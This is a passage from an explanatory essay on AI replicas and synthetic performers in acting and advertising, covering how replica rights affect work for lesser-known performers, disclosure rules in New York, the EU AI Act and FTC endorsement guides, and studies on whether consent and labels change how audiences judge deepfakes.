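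Stronger replica rights may push producers towards synthetic performers if only replicas require consent and payment. Performers could then win excellent terms for replicas that producers no longer want.

How likely a producer is to use a synthetic performer instead of a replica depends on why it wants a particular person. A company that wants Michael Caine to read its advertisement can't use a synthetic performer, because it wants listeners to recognize him. But an insurer that wants a friendly stranger to recommend its policies can. Under cost parity, a replica of an actor saves the insurer no wages, so a synthetic performer becomes the obvious way to save. Stronger rights should therefore help famous performers most, while extras and unknown narrators face most of the new competition.

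This isn't a good reason to weaken replica rights. If producers could copy an unknown actor for free, she would still lose the in-person job, and her face would also appear in the advertisement. Synthetics are attractive because they are cheap, and they would still be cheap if replicas became free. A better response is to make the rules for synthetics about as demanding as those for replicas. The 2026 test is meant to do this for the major studios, and the commercials contract does it by requiring payments to the union's benefit plans, but neither binds advertisers who have never signed a union contract.

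### What audiences are entitled to know

Audiences have a different interest from performers. A viewer who sees an actor recommend a painkiller may reasonably believe that the actor said those words and meant them. The actor's consent to a replica doesn't make either belief true.

New York passed a law in December 2025, effective June 2026, on synthetic performers in advertisements. Anyone who produces a commercial advertisement and knows that it contains a synthetic performer must disclose this conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation, which is less than a day performer's minimum of $1,283, and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio advertisements. It also exempts advertisements for films, games and other expressive works if the synthetic performer appears the same way in the work itself.

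The law defines a synthetic performer much as the union does, so an advertiser must label an invented woman who recommends shampoo but not a replica of a famous actress who does the same. This seems backwards as protection for viewers, who have little reason to trust a woman they know nothing about but may buy the shampoo because they trust the actress. The law makes more sense as protection for human models and actors, since a label may embarrass advertisers into hiring them.

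Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, scheduled to apply from August 2026, covers nearly the opposite cases. It requires those who use AI to make a "deep fake" to disclose that the content is artificial. The definition covers content that resembles existing people and would falsely appear authentic, so it fits a realistic replica even if the person agreed to it. It less clearly covers someone who doesn't exist. The makers of an evidently artistic or fictional work need only disclose the use of AI in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment, and a line in the credits might be enough.

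American advertising rules also offer some protection against false endorsements. Under the Federal Trade Commission's guides, an endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion, and an advertiser may keep using a celebrity's endorsement only while it has good reason to believe the celebrity still holds that view. An actor who licenses her replica to praise any product the advertiser chooses can't meet this requirement in advance. Labeling the advertisement "AI-generated" wouldn't meet it either, because viewers would still assume she liked the product. The guides don't cover political candidates, so they wouldn't apply to an advertisement like the one described earlier.

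### Whether consent and labels change people's minds

In *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), the legal scholars Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace asked Americans to judge deepfakes made without the depicted person's consent. People considered non-pornographic videos substantially less wrong if a label disclosed that they were fictional, but the label made no such difference for pornographic videos. This fits the view that an ordinary deepfake is wrong partly because it deceives people, while a pornographic one wrongs the person it depicts even if nobody believes it.

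Labeling a replica as fake may not protect an actor's reputation if the replica says something vile. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants who received a specific warning that the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning.

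Labels can also make people like the work less. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues showed people AI-made pictures and randomly labelled each as made by a person or an AI. People liked the pictures more, and found them more profound, when told a person had made them. Pictures are not performances, but if the same holds for acting, producers have a commercial reason to leave replicas unlabelled, and voluntary disclosure will be rare where it matters.

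Iwasaki's experiment on recreating a dead woman suggests that consent matters a great deal to the public, at least when the person is dead. Researchers have studied payment much less. They could easily run the same kind of experiment on film replicas, telling some viewers that the actor earned a full fee and others that she earned nothing.

The closest thing to a test so far is the commercial release of *ARC Raiders*, a 2025 shooter by the Swedish company Embark Studios. Embark generated some of the game's dialogue from the voices of actors it had hired and paid for that purpose. A Eurogamer critic still gave the game two stars out of five, partly because of the AI voices, but players had bought more than 12 million copies by January 2026. The actors' agreement evidently couldn't resolve the critic's objection, and most buyers either didn't share it or didn't mind enough to stay away. Embark's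 chief executive, Patrick Söderlund, later told GamesIndustry.biz that the company had re-recorded some of the lines with human actors because a professional actor was better.
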